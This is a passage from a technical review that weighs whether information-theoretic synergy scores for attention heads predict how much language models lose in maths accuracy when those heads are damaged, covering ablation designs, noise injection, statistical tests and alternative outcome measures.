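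Normalising with null models also made results from different definitions of redundancy agree more closely. Liardi and colleagues computed each person's change in synergy under the minimum-mutual-information rule and under another definition, then correlated the two. When they divided synergy by the total, the correlations were 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. When they used null models instead, the correlations were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.79, although only the improvement for psilocybin was statistically significant.

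The same problem could affect the ranking of heads. If heads in the middle layers have more predictable output lengths than heads elsewhere, their pairs have more total information, and synergy will tend to make up more of it. Subtracting redundancy doesn't remove this effect, because synergy overtakes redundancy as the total grows. Neither study of language models describes a correction for it, although Rosas and Mediano co-wrote both the null-model paper and the paper by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. The null-model correction also isn't ready to use on heads. Liardi and colleagues developed it for PID and mention ΦID as a possible extension, and they warn that null models are of little use unless they meaningfully resemble the real system.

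### Earlier tests on image classifiers

Researchers had compared information measures with ablation well before anyone scored attention heads for synergy. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied networks that sort images into classes. They gave each unit a selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

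where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to everything scores 0. They then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so damage tended to be smaller for more selective units. Morcos and colleagues repeated their analyses with mutual information between a unit's activity and the image's class, and report similar results. The class is the right answer, so even information about the right answer was a poor guide to which units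 the network needed. This strengthens the warning for synergy scores, which don't measure information about the answer at all.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) later qualified this result. It found that removing a single unit has little effect on overall accuracy but can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. The units were also more specialised for single classes than the arbitrary mixtures of units that the researchers produced by randomly rotating the network's internal representation. Average accuracy over a whole test set can therefore hide a real dependence on a unit. Similarly, removing a head that a language model needs only for problems about percentages might hardly change its total score on GSM8K.

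Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, explained part of the mismatch by separating the layers. They trained small networks on three image collections, with 35 to 50 random starting points for each setting, and computed three quantities for every neuron:

- entropy, which measures how much the neuron's output varies
- mutual information between the output and the image's class
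- a selectivity measure, which is high if the neuron responds differently to one class than to the rest

A neuron with high entropy isn't necessarily important, because it may be tracking a feature of the image that varies a lot but has no bearing on the class. Similarly, a head whose output length varies in a regular way isn't necessarily important.

Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, in order of each measure. They argue that removing one neuron at a time reveals little, because large networks are so redundant that losing one often has no visible effect. They ranked all the neurons in a digit-recognising network together. Removing those with the lowest entropy or mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random, so the neurons that looked least informative by these measures were among the most important.

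The relation reversed within single layers of networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input. Neurons with more mutual information or selectivity mattered more to performance than others in their layer. Amjad and colleagues explain the reversal by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in later layers generally had higher values on all the measures. But a later layer can't contain more information about the class than the layer before it, so its neurons must carry much of the same information, and the network can do without some of them. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons across the whole network therefore removes early neurons first, and those are harder to replace.

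They conclude that researchers shouldn't compare these quantities across layers, and they suggest partial information decomposition as a way to overcome the limits of measuring neurons one by one. The two studies of language models use decomposition but still rank heads from different layers in a single list.

### Activity and removal in MJev-Spatial

*Jev-Spatial* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attention head's activity from its importance in a model where heads affect the answer unusually directly. The paper's model, MJev-Spatial, answers spatial questions about images by choosing among candidate answers instead of writing text. Sixteen attention heads each give every candidate a number, and the model picks the candidate with the highest average. There are no later layers between these heads and the choice.

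For each head, Qin and colleagues measured how widely its numbers differed between candidates, which is a measure of its activity. Separately, they removed the head's contribution from the average and scored the model again. Three of the sixteen heads illustrate the result:

| Head | Activity on multiple-choice questions | Points lost on multiple choice | Points lost on pointing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
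| 2 | 2.394 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 1.202 | 0.050 | 0.102 |
| 11 | 0.447 | 0.051 | 0.000 |

Head 2 was the most active of the sixteen heads and head 11 the least, yet removing head 11 reduced accuracy more on multiple-choice questions. On pointing tasks, where the model picks a location in the image, removing head 2 reduced accuracy more, as expected. On length estimation, removing head 2 had no effect, and removing head 11 made the estimates slightly better.

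All the losses are so small that their order may be accidental. They are probably small because the heads nearly always favoured the same candidates, so the other fifteen could make up for any one of them. Qin and colleagues didn't remove several heads together, which would have tested this. Their activity measure isn't a synergy score, so the analysis supports only the general caution that the strength of a head's activity doesn't show how much the model would lose without it, even when the head contributes directly to the choice.

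### The score as a guide to where to look

Zhang and colleagues could accept most of these objections. They say they use the distinction between composition and preservation "only as an operational criterion", and they base their claim that heads are functionally important on interventions. On this view, a high score provides a hypothesis about which heads are worth damaging, which can be useful even if the reasoning behind it is incomplete.

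As a hypothesis, a high score also takes little compute to produce. Testing 1,000 heads one at a time on 100 problems each requires a model to generate 100,000 answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored each model's heads from ten answers.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored versions of Pythia-1B, a small language model, saved throughout its training. The peak in the middle layers, which untrained networks lack, emerged gradually. This makes it more plausible that the score tracks something the model has learned. But training changes many things at once, possibly including how predictable the heads' output lengths are, so the gradual emergence of the peak doesn't show that the model uses the synergy.

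Even if ranking heads by their scores repeatedly predicted accuracy loss in many models, that would show that the ranking is good at finding important heads, but not that synergy makes them important.

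## What happens to accuracy when high-scoring components are damaged?

In both main studies, models solved fewer maths problems after the researchers damaged the most synergistic components than after they damaged the same number of redundant ones. Both studies plot the accuracies in charts but give no values in the text, so the text shows which kind of damage was worse but not by how much.

### Noise in heads and experts

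Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the effects on MATH accuracy of adding noise to the synergistic core (here the top quarter of heads), the redundant core, and random components. Each set had the same number of parameters, so differences in the amount of the model damaged can't explain a larger loss.

The researchers added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a normal distribution) to the query and output weights of each chosen head. The query weights help determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the output weights determine what it writes into the residual stream. A damaged head therefore attends to partly wrong tokens and writes a distorted version of their information. The researchers left the key and value weights unchanged. In many current models, several heads share key and value weights, so adding noise to them would also damage heads outside the chosen set.

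In DeepSeek V2 Lite, the researchers added noise to all the weights of each chosen expert, which affects only the tokens that the model sends through that expert. If the model uses its synergistic experts more often than its redundant ones, the same amount of noise will disturb more of the answer when it is added to the synergistic experts. The researchers don't report how often the model used each set of experts.

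The paper describes the results for all the models together. Noise in the synergistic core reduced accuracy substantially more than noise in random components, and noise in the redundant core reduced it least. The paper doesn't state how strong the noise was, how many MATH questions the models answered, or how many random subsets were tried. A separate experiment on the models' word probabilities averaged results over five random orders, but the paper mentions no such repetition for accuracy.

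The strength of the noise matters because it can create or hide a difference. With very weak noise, no model would lose accuracy, and with very strong noise every model would score close to zero. Noise of a given strength also doesn't damage all heads equally. If $v$ is the vector that a head has fetched and $E$ is the noise in its output weights, the head adds an unwanted vector $Ev$ to the residual stream, with a length of roughly

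$$\lVert Ev \rVert \approx \sigma \sqrt{d}\, \lVert v \rVert$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ is the number of entries in the residual stream's vector. The length $\lVert v \rVert$ is the activity that the researchers recorded to compute the scores. If they used the same $\sigma$ for every head, the heads with the largest activity put the most noise into the stream. The synergy–redundancy ranking doesn't even this out, because mutual information ignores the overall scale of a variable. So part of the loss could reflect how loud the synergistic heads are, unless the researchers adjusted the noise for each head. Setting a head to zero avoids this problem, since a silenced head adds nothing.

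Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat mathematical reasoning as a proxy for generalisation, and they use the result to explain why other groups could remove middle layers from language models with little loss of performance. They suggest that those groups tested tasks that don't require much integration of information, and Riedl and Rosas make a similar suggestion. If this is right, the noise that hurts performance on MATH should do much less harm on a task that needs no integration, but the accuracy test doesn't include such a task.

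### Heads removed in order

*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the first version of *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, reported that losing key synergistic heads caused a "performance crash of up to 400 percent". Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must measure something else. It might compare two losses, such as 40 points under targeted removal and 10 under random removal, but the paper doesn't define it.

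The figure appeared only in the first version of the paper, which also presented the result as confirming that the synergistic components are the "physical entity of abstract reasoning". The rewritten version claims only that the heads are functionally important.

The experiment itself compares removing synergistic heads first, redundant heads first and heads in random order. After removing the first $k$ heads in an order $\pi$, Zhang and colleagues calculate

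$$\text{Acc}_{\pi}(k) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Ans}(M_{\setminus A_k^{\pi}}(x)) = y\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of GSM8K questions in the test, and each question $x$ has a correct answer $y$. The set $A_k^{\pi}$ contains the removed heads, and $M_{\setminus A_k^{\pi}}$ is the model without them. $\text{Ans}$ extracts the final number from the model's response, and the bracket is 1 if that number is correct and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the share of questions answered correctly, recalculated as more heads are removed. A response that breaks down before reaching a number counts as wrong, as does one with an arithmetic mistake.

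The researchers removed a head by setting its query and output weights to zero. Zeroing the output weights stops the head from writing to the residual stream. If only its query weights were zero, the head would give all the earlier tokens equal weight and still write their average into the stream.

All three curves start at the intact model's accuracy. If the removal continued to the end, they would also finish at the same point, because by then the model would have lost every head outside its first and last layers, whatever the order. The order can make a difference only in between, so the result depends on how far apart the curves are there. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on five models:

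| Model | Training | Reported effect of removing synergistic heads first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | Faster loss than in the other two orders |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | Faster loss than in the other two orders |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | Larger loss than in the other two orders |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Base | A gap from random removal, perhaps with a smoother decline than in smaller models |
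| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | A comparison with random removal in conditional terms only |

A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests. The researchers write that if Llama's accuracy falls faster when high-scoring components are removed than when random ones are, the ranking is meaningful beyond the Qwen family. They don't state outright in their description of Llama that it did.

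In their summary, they describe removing synergistic heads first as "consistently" worse than removing redundant heads first, but only "typically" worse than removing heads at random. They don't say which models or numbers of removed heads are the exceptions.

The comparison with random removal is the more important of the two. Suppose a model loses 10 points without its synergistic heads, 10 points without the same number of random heads, and 2 points without its redundant heads. The synergistic heads would look five times as important as the redundant ones but would matter no more than random heads. The ranking would only have identified heads the model can spare, which is useful for shrinking the model but gives little evidence of where it reasons. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report that random damage fell between the other two kinds, so on their account the ranking identifies both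 especially important and especially dispensable heads. The corresponding claim about Zhang and colleagues' models is weaker because it includes the word "typically".

Zhang and colleagues describe $D$ only as an evaluation subset of GSM8K and don't say how many questions it contains. They repeated the random order with several seeds "when available" and plotted the average, but they don't say how many seeds they used or which models had only one. They also don't describe error bars. Without this information, a reader can't calculate how likely it is that a gap between two curves arose by chance.

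### How large a gap could arise by chance?

Suppose that a model solves 60% of 200 questions after losing random heads and 50% after losing the same number of synergistic heads. Another 200 questions would have given somewhat different percentages. If the two results came from separate samples of questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.097$$

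or about 10 points. A 10-point gap would then be compatible with a true difference of almost nothing, and also with one of nearly 20 points.

In practice both damaged models can answer the same 200 questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose that both models solve 90 of the questions and both fail 70. Those 160 questions don't help to tell the two kinds of damage apart. Of the other 40, suppose that 30 fail only under targeted removal and 10 fail only under random removal. If both kinds of damage were equally harmful, the 40 would split about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, compares the actual split with an even one:

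$$z = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{30 + 10}} \approx 3.2$$

A value at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The unpaired calculation for the same accuracies gives a $z$ of only 2.0, and a value at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. If 60 questions failed only under targeted removal and 40 only under random removal, the accuracies would still be 50% and 60%, but $z$ would fall to 2.0. Judging the gap between the two percentages therefore requires each model's results on individual questions, which neither group reports.

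More questions would also help. With all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, the unpaired margin in this example would shrink to about 4 points. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, makes a run repeatable but doesn't remove the uncertainty. A small change to the weights can still change one early token, and with it the rest of the solution, so some questions will switch between right and wrong for that reason alone.

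If the synergistic-first curve lies below the random curve at ten successive points, that is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the heads missing at one point are still missing at the next. If the questions are also the same, an accidental gap at the start can persist along much of the curve.

Agreement between models is better evidence. If the ranking had nothing to do with importance, removing synergistic heads first would be worse than removing redundant heads first in about half of all models. The chance of it being worse in all five of Zhang and colleagues' models would then be $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. The evidence is a little weaker than this because three of the five are Qwen3 models and probably resemble one another. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same order with a different benchmark and kind of damage. The difference between synergistic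 and redundant heads is therefore unlikely to be pure sampling error in both studies. The difference between synergistic and random heads is less certain because it depends on an unknown number of random draws.

### Which random heads, and how many?

Some random sets of heads do far more damage than others, so random removal is an inconsistent baseline. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and losing one particular head ruins its arithmetic. A random order has a one in ten chance of putting that head among the first 100. Otherwise, removing the first 100 heads might look almost harmless. Even with three random orders, there is a 73% chance that none of them puts the critical head in its first 100. A ranking that put this head near the top for any reason would look excellent by comparison.

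Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed heads from four small models and found that individual heads can matter a great deal.

Random removal can also be very harmful on average. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a similar accuracy test in which the researchers chose heads by activation patching, a method that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. Before the damage, the model solved 65.63% of the problems when it wrote out its steps. Zeroing the chosen heads reduced this to 0%, and zeroing a random selection reduced it to 37.50%. So the model would have lost about 28 of those 66 points even if the heads had been chosen at random. Both non-zero percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests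 that the test may have used as few as 32 problems.

One way to deal with this variation is to compare the targeted set with many random sets. If removing the synergistic heads lowers accuracy more than removing any of 19 random sets of the same size, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. With only five random sets, the chance would be 1 in 6. This comparison tests the ranking against random selection in general, whereas McNemar's test with a single random set shows only that one particular set of heads matters more than another.

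The ranking of heads also varies with the solutions used to compute it. Mishra repeated the procedure several times, ranking the heads on a new sample of solutions each time, and compared the accuracy left after pruning by two different rankings. Neither ranking used synergy; both scored each head by how much the model's prediction loss rose without it, but they measured the loss on different tokens. The accuracy gap between them had a standard deviation across repetitions of 6 to 10 percentage points in models with 1.5 billion parameters and 17 to 21 points in models with 7 billion. In one of the larger models, the three repetitions gave gaps of −7, +23 and −19 points. Resampling the solutions added more uncertainty than sampling the test questions.

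Zhang and colleagues rank the heads using one sample of ten questions and don't describe repeating the ranking with another ten. Synergy rankings may be more stable than Mishra's because they average over all of a head's partners. But only repeating the experiment with a second sample would show whether the same heads rank highest and the curve stays the same.

The number of heads removed also matters. Even when Mishra removed the heads ranked least important first, accuracy fell to half its original value once 12% to 15% of the heads were gone. Accuracy stayed near the intact model's level for a while and then dropped sharply. On the flat part of this curve, even a good ranking may show no advantage over a bad one, and at the bottom all rankings look alike because the model solves almost nothing. Mishra therefore compared rankings only on models whose curve had a measured point between 25%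 and 50% of the original accuracy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, this meant removing heads one at a time near the drop, because larger steps had skipped it.

Zhang and colleagues' cumulative design can reveal such a drop if the steps are small enough. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues damaged a fixed quarter of the heads, which gives one point on the curve. It isn't clear whether a quarter is a suitable amount, because adding noise to that many heads may do less harm than removing them, and their models are different from Mishra's. But if it were far too much, all three kinds of damage would have left the models with almost no correct answers, and the researchers could hardly have found a substantial difference.

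### Models trained to reason at length

Many current models are specially trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. No published study appears to test a synergy–redundancy ranking by damaging components of such a model and measuring the loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used four base models and one instruction-tuned model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues included Qwen 3, whose standard chat versions can reason at length, but they don't say which version they used or whether it reasoned at length, and they present no separate result for long reasoning.

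The result may differ in reasoning models. Riedl and Rosas argue that a model can integrate only so much information while it produces one token. If it writes down intermediate results, it can replace one difficult act of integration with a series of easier steps that draw on earlier text. They therefore predict that reasoning models have less synergy in each pass through their layers than standard models do. If so, damage to the most synergistic heads might matter less. This is a conjecture that they haven't tested.

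Answer length also affects how much accuracy a damaged model loses. If damage leaves a model with a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single error ruins the solution, the model will complete a 10-step solution correctly 90% of the time but a 100-step solution only 37% of the time. A model that checks its work might catch some of those errors and do better than this. It's hard to predict whether the accumulation of errors or the checking would have the larger effect, so results from short answers can't replace a test on long ones.

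Mishra's experiment comes closest to filling the gap. Two of the four models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that they learned from the long solutions of a larger reasoning model. The other two were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. In a first run on 150 GSM8K questions, the distilled models were about as sensitive to the loss of heads as their counterparts:

| Size | Distilled reasoning model | Instruction-tuned model |
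|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 11.9% of heads | 13.1% of heads |
| 7 billion parameters | 15.1% of heads | 15.1% of heads |

The percentages are the shares of heads that Mishra had to remove, starting with the least important, to halve the model's accuracy. They don't suggest that training on long solutions makes a model much more or less dependent on its heads overall, and they can't show whether it depends on the synergistic heads in particular.

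Even this experiment may not have captured long reasoning well. Mishra limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model of this type. In the main test, the intact 7-billion-parameter distilled model solved 71% of the questions, while the instruction-tuned model of the same size solved 91%. This may be because the limit cut off some of the distilled model's solutions before it reached an answer.

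*H-Probes* (2026) reports a test on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, in which the researchers removed directions in its hidden vectors instead of heads. They found directions that represent distances within a hierarchical structure by training a probe, a simple model that reads information out of hidden vectors. On GSM8K questions that the intact model had answered correctly, removing these directions reduced accuracy by 5.49 points, compared with 2.75 points for an equal number of random directions.

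Targeted removal reduces accuracy twice as much as random removal, but both losses are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 364 questions, of which the model would have failed 20 after targeted removal and 10 after random removal. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions the two groups share. If all 10 were among the 20, the model failed 10 questions only after targeted removal and none only after random removal, which gives a $z$ of 3.2. If the groups had no questions in common, $z$ would be 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers also removed the distance directions together with another set, which represents depth in the hierarchy. Accuracy fell by only 4.40 points, less than when they removed the distance directions alone, so differences of about a point in this test are probably too small to interpret.

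## Is a change in word probabilities or inner states a loss of performance?

Both main studies also include experiments that damage the model without checking whether its answers are right. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how far damage shifts the model's word probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues measured how far it changes the vectors inside the model. But the probabilities and vectors can change a lot without the model getting worse at maths.

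### Behaviour divergence

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the intact model's probabilities, $p$, with the damaged model's, $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is large when the damaged model assigns little probability to a token to which the intact model assigns a high probability. The researchers average it over all the tokens of a response and call the result behaviour divergence.

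Both models read the same text at every step. The intact model writes the response, and the researchers feed its tokens to the damaged model, which only supplies probabilities. Suppose the intact model writes "7 × 8 = 56" where the damaged model would have written 54. The disagreement counts at that token, but the damaged model then reads 56 and continues from there, so the error doesn't compound. If it continued from 54, the two models would be reading different texts, and every later difference would partly reflect the texts rather than the damage.

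In an accuracy test, errors compound. The damaged model has to continue from the incorrect 54 it wrote, which may ruin the solution unless the model corrects the mistake. Behaviour divergence measures neither the compounding nor the correction.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed more and more components from four models. In all four, removing the most synergistic components first caused more divergence than removing components in random order. The researchers didn't include a comparison that removed the redundant components first.

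They ran five random orders for comparison, so a ranking unrelated to divergence would have a 1 in 6 chance of beating them all in a given model. If the synergistic order beat all five in all four models, the probability of this happening by chance would be $(1/6)^4$, or about 0.08%, assuming the models are independent.

Behaviour divergence has the practical advantage of working for open-ended prompts that have no correct answer, which is why the researchers chose it. It also gives a graded result for every token, whereas a maths problem gives only one right-or-wrong result.

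But most of the prompts may have required no mathematical reasoning. If the researchers used the same 60 prompts as for the scores, only ten involved numbers. The result would then show that synergistic components strongly influence the model's writing in general. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues make a stronger claim when they call the divergence a proxy for performance.

### Changed probabilities, changed words and changed answers

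Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point in an answer. Here are two ways in which damage could change their probabilities:

| Intact model | Damaged model | KL divergence (nats) | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.31 | Same |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0008 | Different |

The divergence in the top row is almost 400 times as large as in the bottom row, but a model that always takes the most probable token would still write the same token. The tiny change in the bottom row would make it write a different one. Even then, the answer might not change, because the two tokens could be "so" and "therefore". If the intact model was about to write a wrong number, a different token could be an improvement.

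*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures how often the most probable token changes at a given divergence. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 models. Most of the copies were compressed to save memory, but some had whole layers removed or random noise added to their weights. As in the behaviour-divergence experiment, each copy read the same text as the original.

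Felicio found that, for a given model and collection of texts, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the average KL divergence. This supports part of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' reading. They used the same model and prompts for both orders of removing heads, so the order that produced more divergence probably also changed more of the model's word choices. However, Felicio didn't remove selected heads, and the square-root rule began to fail above about 0.25 nats, which heavy damage could easily exceed.

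The relation doesn't carry over well from one kind of text to another. Across models and texts, the number of changed tokens per unit of $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ varied fourfold. Felicio attributes most of the variation between texts to averaging. Suppose that damage causes a divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 25 tokens. The average is 0.01, and so is the average if one token has a divergence of 0.25 and the other 24 have none. But if the chance of a changed token follows the square root of the divergence at that token, the evenly spread damage will change five times as many tokens:

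$$25 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 2.5 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 1 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$$

On GSM8K, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, and Felicio found fewer changed tokens there than on ordinary text with the same average divergence. Divergence on open-ended prompts therefore poorly predicts how many words would change in a maths solution.

Felicio recommends another measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Across the 802 copies, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation. This ratio holds only as an average over many tokens. In the two-token examples, total variation is 0.30 where the word stays the same and 0.02 where it changes. A researcher who already has both models' probabilities can count the changed tokens directly.

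A model's answers can change without becoming less accurate overall. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, treats accuracy as a measure of capability. It treats KL divergence and the share of answers that switch between right and wrong, in either direction, as measures of distance, and finds that these two correlate well. If damage turns 20 of 200 answers from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right, 40 answers have switched but accuracy is unchanged.

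Heavy damage to a trained model will probably turn more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so a large behaviour divergence is a reason to expect lower accuracy. It doesn't show how far accuracy will fall, or whether it will fall more on maths than on other tasks.

### Taking out a layer

Zhang and colleagues tested whole layers as well as heads. They took away the work of one layer, $s$, and measured how much the contribution of a later layer, $l$, changed. They did this in four ways:

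- They skipped layer $s$ throughout, so that its output was the same as its input both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the answer.
- They skipped layer $s$ only while the model read the prompt. The layer worked normally afterwards, so any effect on later tokens had to come through what the model had stored about the prompt.
- They subtracted the contribution of layer $s$ from the input of layer $l$ and recomputed only layer $l$. The layers in between kept their normal outputs, so this isolates what layer $l$ takes directly from layer $s$.
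- They made the same subtraction but measured the change only at later positions in the generated answer, to see whether the model reuses the contribution as it continues writing.

The outcome in each case is the relative disturbance

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\big\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l) \big\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l \rVert_2}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream in the intact model and $\bar h$ is the stream after the intervention. The difference $h_{l+1}-h_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream. A disturbance of 0 means that the layer adds exactly what it did before, and a disturbance of 1 means that the change is as long as the normal contribution.

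In all four experiments, removing middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers are functionally important for later computation related to reasoning. In their abstract, they mention "larger downstream changes and accuracy drops" together, but the accuracy drops come only from the separate test on attention heads. They don't report how many problems a model solves after losing a middle layer.

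### How a small contribution inflates the disturbance

The formula divides the length of the change in a later layer's contribution by the length of its normal contribution. Suppose an intervention changes the contributions of two later layers, each by a vector of length 2. If the first layer normally adds a vector of length 20 and the second adds one of length 1, their disturbances are 0.1 and 2. The second layer seems 20 times as dependent on the missing layer, although both changes alter the residual stream by the same amount.

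Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when they describe the calculation in detail. The constant hardly affects a case like this one.

Their averaging can make the problem worse. In the subtraction experiments, they calculate a ratio at each token and then take the mean. If 99 tokens have a disturbance of 0.1 and one token with a tiny normal contribution has a disturbance of 20, the mean is 0.3, three times the typical value. When they skip a layer, they average each later layer's contributions over all the tokens before comparing them. Contributions that point in opposite directions then cancel, which can shrink the denominator. Changes can cancel in the same way, which would hide a real disturbance.

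### Disturbed layers and changed predictions

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) had used almost the same experiments and formula on Llama 3.1 70B, mostly with ten GSM8K problems. It used the largest disturbance over all tokens and prompts instead of the mean, because a model might need some layers only rarely. The maximum is even more sensitive than the mean to a single tiny denominator.

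They also measured how much skipping a layer changed the model's output probabilities. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers added, but these layers were as important to the model's predictions as the earlier ones. Whatever a late layer adds to the residual stream can reach the output without any other layer using it. The last layer, for example, has no later layers to affect, but its contribution still affects every prediction.

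A large disturbance can also leave the predictions unchanged. The model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If the disturbance raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change.

It is also unclear whether disturbances have much to do with reasoning. Csordás and colleagues calculated the depth of the layers that most affect computation at later tokens. If harder problems required longer chains of computation inside the model, we would expect these layers to be deeper for those problems. They found no such shift, either for more difficult MATH problems or for questions that require more steps. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their disturbances on reasoning problems with disturbances on text that needs no reasoning, so their maps could describe how a model produces any kind of text.

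### Information scores after an intervention

Some researchers damage a model and then measure information again instead of testing performance. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) studied LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They used PID to divide the information that the image and the question give about the answer. They then repeated the decomposition after blocking, in all 32 layers, the attention that carries information from the image tokens to the question tokens.

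When this route was blocked, total information at the final layer rose from 23.20 to 25.20 bits for questions about spatial relations, and synergy rose from 0.85 to 1.07 bits. These increases would count as an improvement if more information about the answer meant better performance. Wu and colleagues interpret them as inefficient compensation for the lost route. They had predicted that synergy, total information and information unique to the image would all increase, which happened in two of the six tasks.

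The study doesn't report accuracy after the blocking. Wu and colleagues had selected questions that the intact model answered correctly, so they could easily have measured the loss by counting the wrong answers. They kept those answers in the new decomposition but don't say how many there were.

The bit values are also hard to take literally. The paper describes the target as discrete in one place and as the model's score for the correct answer in another. Getting 23 bits of information about a discrete answer would require at least 8 million possible answers, but the researchers used roughly 900 questions per task. The researchers themselves advise caution about the absolute values. The experiment therefore shows that blocking attention changes the scores, but not whether the model can still answer the questions.

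### Perplexity as a measure of integration

Shin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Why large language models cannot possess consciousness*, treated the effect of ablation itself as a measure of integration. They based their argument on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate. Calculating this quantity exactly isn't feasible for a language model. The researchers instead removed one attention head from the first layer of GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity,

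$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i)\Big)$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token of a real sentence. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, so it can show when removing a head improves the predictions. KL divergence from the intact model is positive whether they improve or get worse. Without the head, GPT-2 predicted three of the five test sentences slightly better. Perplexity fell from 90.02 to 84.32 for a sentence about artificial intelligence in medicine, but rose from 136.93 to 148.22 for one about perplexity.

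Shin and colleagues take the mostly small effects as a sign that GPT-2 has little integration, and they conclude that such models aren't conscious. But one head and five sentences are very little evidence about the whole model, and other heads may have compensated for the missing one. Also, if integration means the harm done by removing a head, heads with more integration are more important by definition, so researchers couldn't test this measure against ablation as they did the synergy scores.

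Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how well it solves problems. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and damage to the model lowers the probability of one crucial digit from 0.9 to 0.3. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only 1.1%, but the model may now write the wrong digit and get the wrong answer.

### Which outcome answers which question?

| Measured after damage | Question it can answer |
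|---|---|
| Relative disturbance | Do later layers add something different to the residual stream? |
| KL divergence on shared text | How far do the model's word probabilities move? |
| Share of changed top tokens | How often would the model choose a different next word? |
| Recalculated PID terms | Does the pattern of information change? |
| Perplexity on real text | Does the model predict this text less well? |
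| Share of correct answers | Does the model solve fewer problems? |

Only the share of correct answers can show that damage has made a model worse at solving reasoning problems. Behaviour divergence adds evidence that synergistic components influence what a model writes, and its random baseline is better documented than that of the accuracy test in either main study. The layer experiments add evidence that later layers depend on the middle ones, but not that the middle layers are needed for correct answers.

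## What else could explain the loss of accuracy?

The heads with the highest synergy scores are mostly in the middle layers, whereas random heads come from all over the model. If removing middle-layer heads hurts accuracy more than removing others, regardless of their scores, then removing high-scoring heads will reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, even if the scores carry no information about individual heads.

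### Layer position

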